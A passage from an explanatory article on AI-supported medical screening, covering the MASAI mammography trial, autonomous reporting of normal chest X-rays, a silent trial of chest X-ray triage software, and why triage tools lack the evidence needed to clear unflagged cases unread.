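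In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The cancer counts and the number of readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
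| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI support was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just inside the limit of 1.20. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers with AI support and 93 without, so even in a trial of 106,000 women, the comparison depended on fewer than 200 cases.

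The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret, though it looks more impressive. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only about 11, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Finding them early may save lives, or some may never have caused harm, but they raise the measured sensitivity either way. Interval cancers are therefore the better test of whether a single reader missed more.

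The trial also can't isolate the effect of removing the second reader, because the radiologists reading those women's mammograms also had the program's scores and, for some mammograms, its marks. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same program in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening scored 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. If that held in MASAI, more than half of the interval cancers came from the mammograms with one reader. Those mammograms are the nearest equivalent to an unflagged pile, but the published results include no separate comparison for them.

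### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Some developers and radiologists want to go further and let software report normal chest X-rays by itself. The pressure to do so is strong in the UK. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimated 330,000 X-rays there that had waited more than 30 days for a report.

The practice is nevertheless currently illegal in the UK. Nash and colleagues explain that UK rules on medical radiation require a human operator to sign off each report. The rules also define a report as an evaluation of what the image means for the patient, which may go beyond what is visible. For example, a lifelong smoker who has a cough and is losing weight may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

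The European Union has been more permissive. Oxipit obtained the first European certification for software that independently reports chest X-rays with no abnormality, and Vara's certification for mammograms followed in September 2026. In the United States, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* (Palmer, 2026) describes two products that draft chest X-ray reports. A radiologist still reviews the drafts, so neither product clears X-rays on its own.

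The best recent evidence on how many cases such software would miss comes from a *silent trial*, in which a program runs on real patients' images without influencing their care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran Annalise's program on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over a year. It classified 12,422 (20%) as normal. Radiologists had recorded an abnormality on roughly 750 of those. After excluding 412 cases in which language software had misread the radiologist's report, experts reviewed the disagreements and found 31 clinically significant misses.

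Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05%, which is 31 out of 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still read 50,661 of those, so the elusion of the unread pile is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%. This is close to the 0.23% in the running example. The published summary doesn't give the total number of clinically significant findings, so recall for them can't be calculated from it.

The true number of misses may also be higher. The experts looked at disagreements, so they had no reason to re-read the roughly 11,700 X-rays that both the program and the radiologist had called normal. In LungIMPACT, 33 of 558 lung cancers were in such X-rays. Software that repeats a radiologist's miss is no worse than the radiologist, so shared misses matter less for comparing the two than for estimating how many patients would get a false all-clear.

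Developers can reduce misses by making the software call fewer X-rays normal. Nash and colleagues report studies with sensitivities above 99%, but specificity fell to 28–67%, so people would still have to read a third to nearly three quarters of the normal X-rays. Researchers also disagree on what "normal" means, for example in an elderly patient with long-standing lung changes. Nobody has settled who is responsible when the software is wrong.

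The software's performance can also change after installation, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. Once people stop reading the X-rays that the software calls normal, they no longer notice its errors during ordinary work. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random sample of these X-rays. At an elusion of 0.25%, an average of one in 400 would contain a significant miss, so a sudden rise could take months to show up in a small sample. AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* quotes a specialist, Gefter, who says that autonomous software would need reliable, continuous detection of such changes and that methods for this don't yet exist.

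### Evidence that a reordering tool does not need

These two steps and ordinary reordering require very different evidence about the cases that software misses.

| Arrangement | Who reads the low-scoring items | Evidence about the cases the software misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | The usual reader | The software's sensitivity on a test set |
| MASAI | One radiologist instead of two | Interval cancers over two years among 106,000 women, with a limit set in advance |
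| Autonomous reporting | Nobody | Misses among the items called normal, then continued checks after installation |
| Informal neglect of unflagged items | On paper, the usual reader | The software's sensitivity on a test set |

The maker of a reordering tool doesn't have to show what eventually happens to patients whose cases aren't flagged. That is reasonable if someone reads those cases properly, because the reader is then responsible for finding any disease. If the reader only glances at unflagged cases or never gets to them, the department is relying on the software to rule out disease, as it would if it used the software to clear cases. But the evidence only supports using the software to set the reading order.

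The UK's signature rule forbids software from issuing a normal report alone, but a radiologist who signs an unflagged X-ray after a few seconds complies with it. The patient then gets little more protection than under autonomous reporting, and the department has no reason to arrange the random re-reading that autonomous reporting would need.

The possible loss is large compared with what the formal trials allowed. MASAI's limit of 20% more interval cancers equalled about 5% of all cancers in the standard arm, and the Swedish researchers followed women for two years to establish that a loss of that size had not occurred. In the running example, a department that stopped reading the unflagged items would miss up to 10% of its true cases, and it could stop without running any study.

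A triage tool's threshold is also usually wrong for clearing items. The tool has to flag few items to get the urgent ones read sooner, so in the running example it leaves 88% unflagged. Annalise's program called only 20% of X-rays normal in the silent trial, because a missed case does more harm when nobody else will look. A department that can't read everything would do better to choose a much stricter threshold for clearing, clear only the items below it, and audit those. Readers could then spend the time saved on the rest of the unflagged items.
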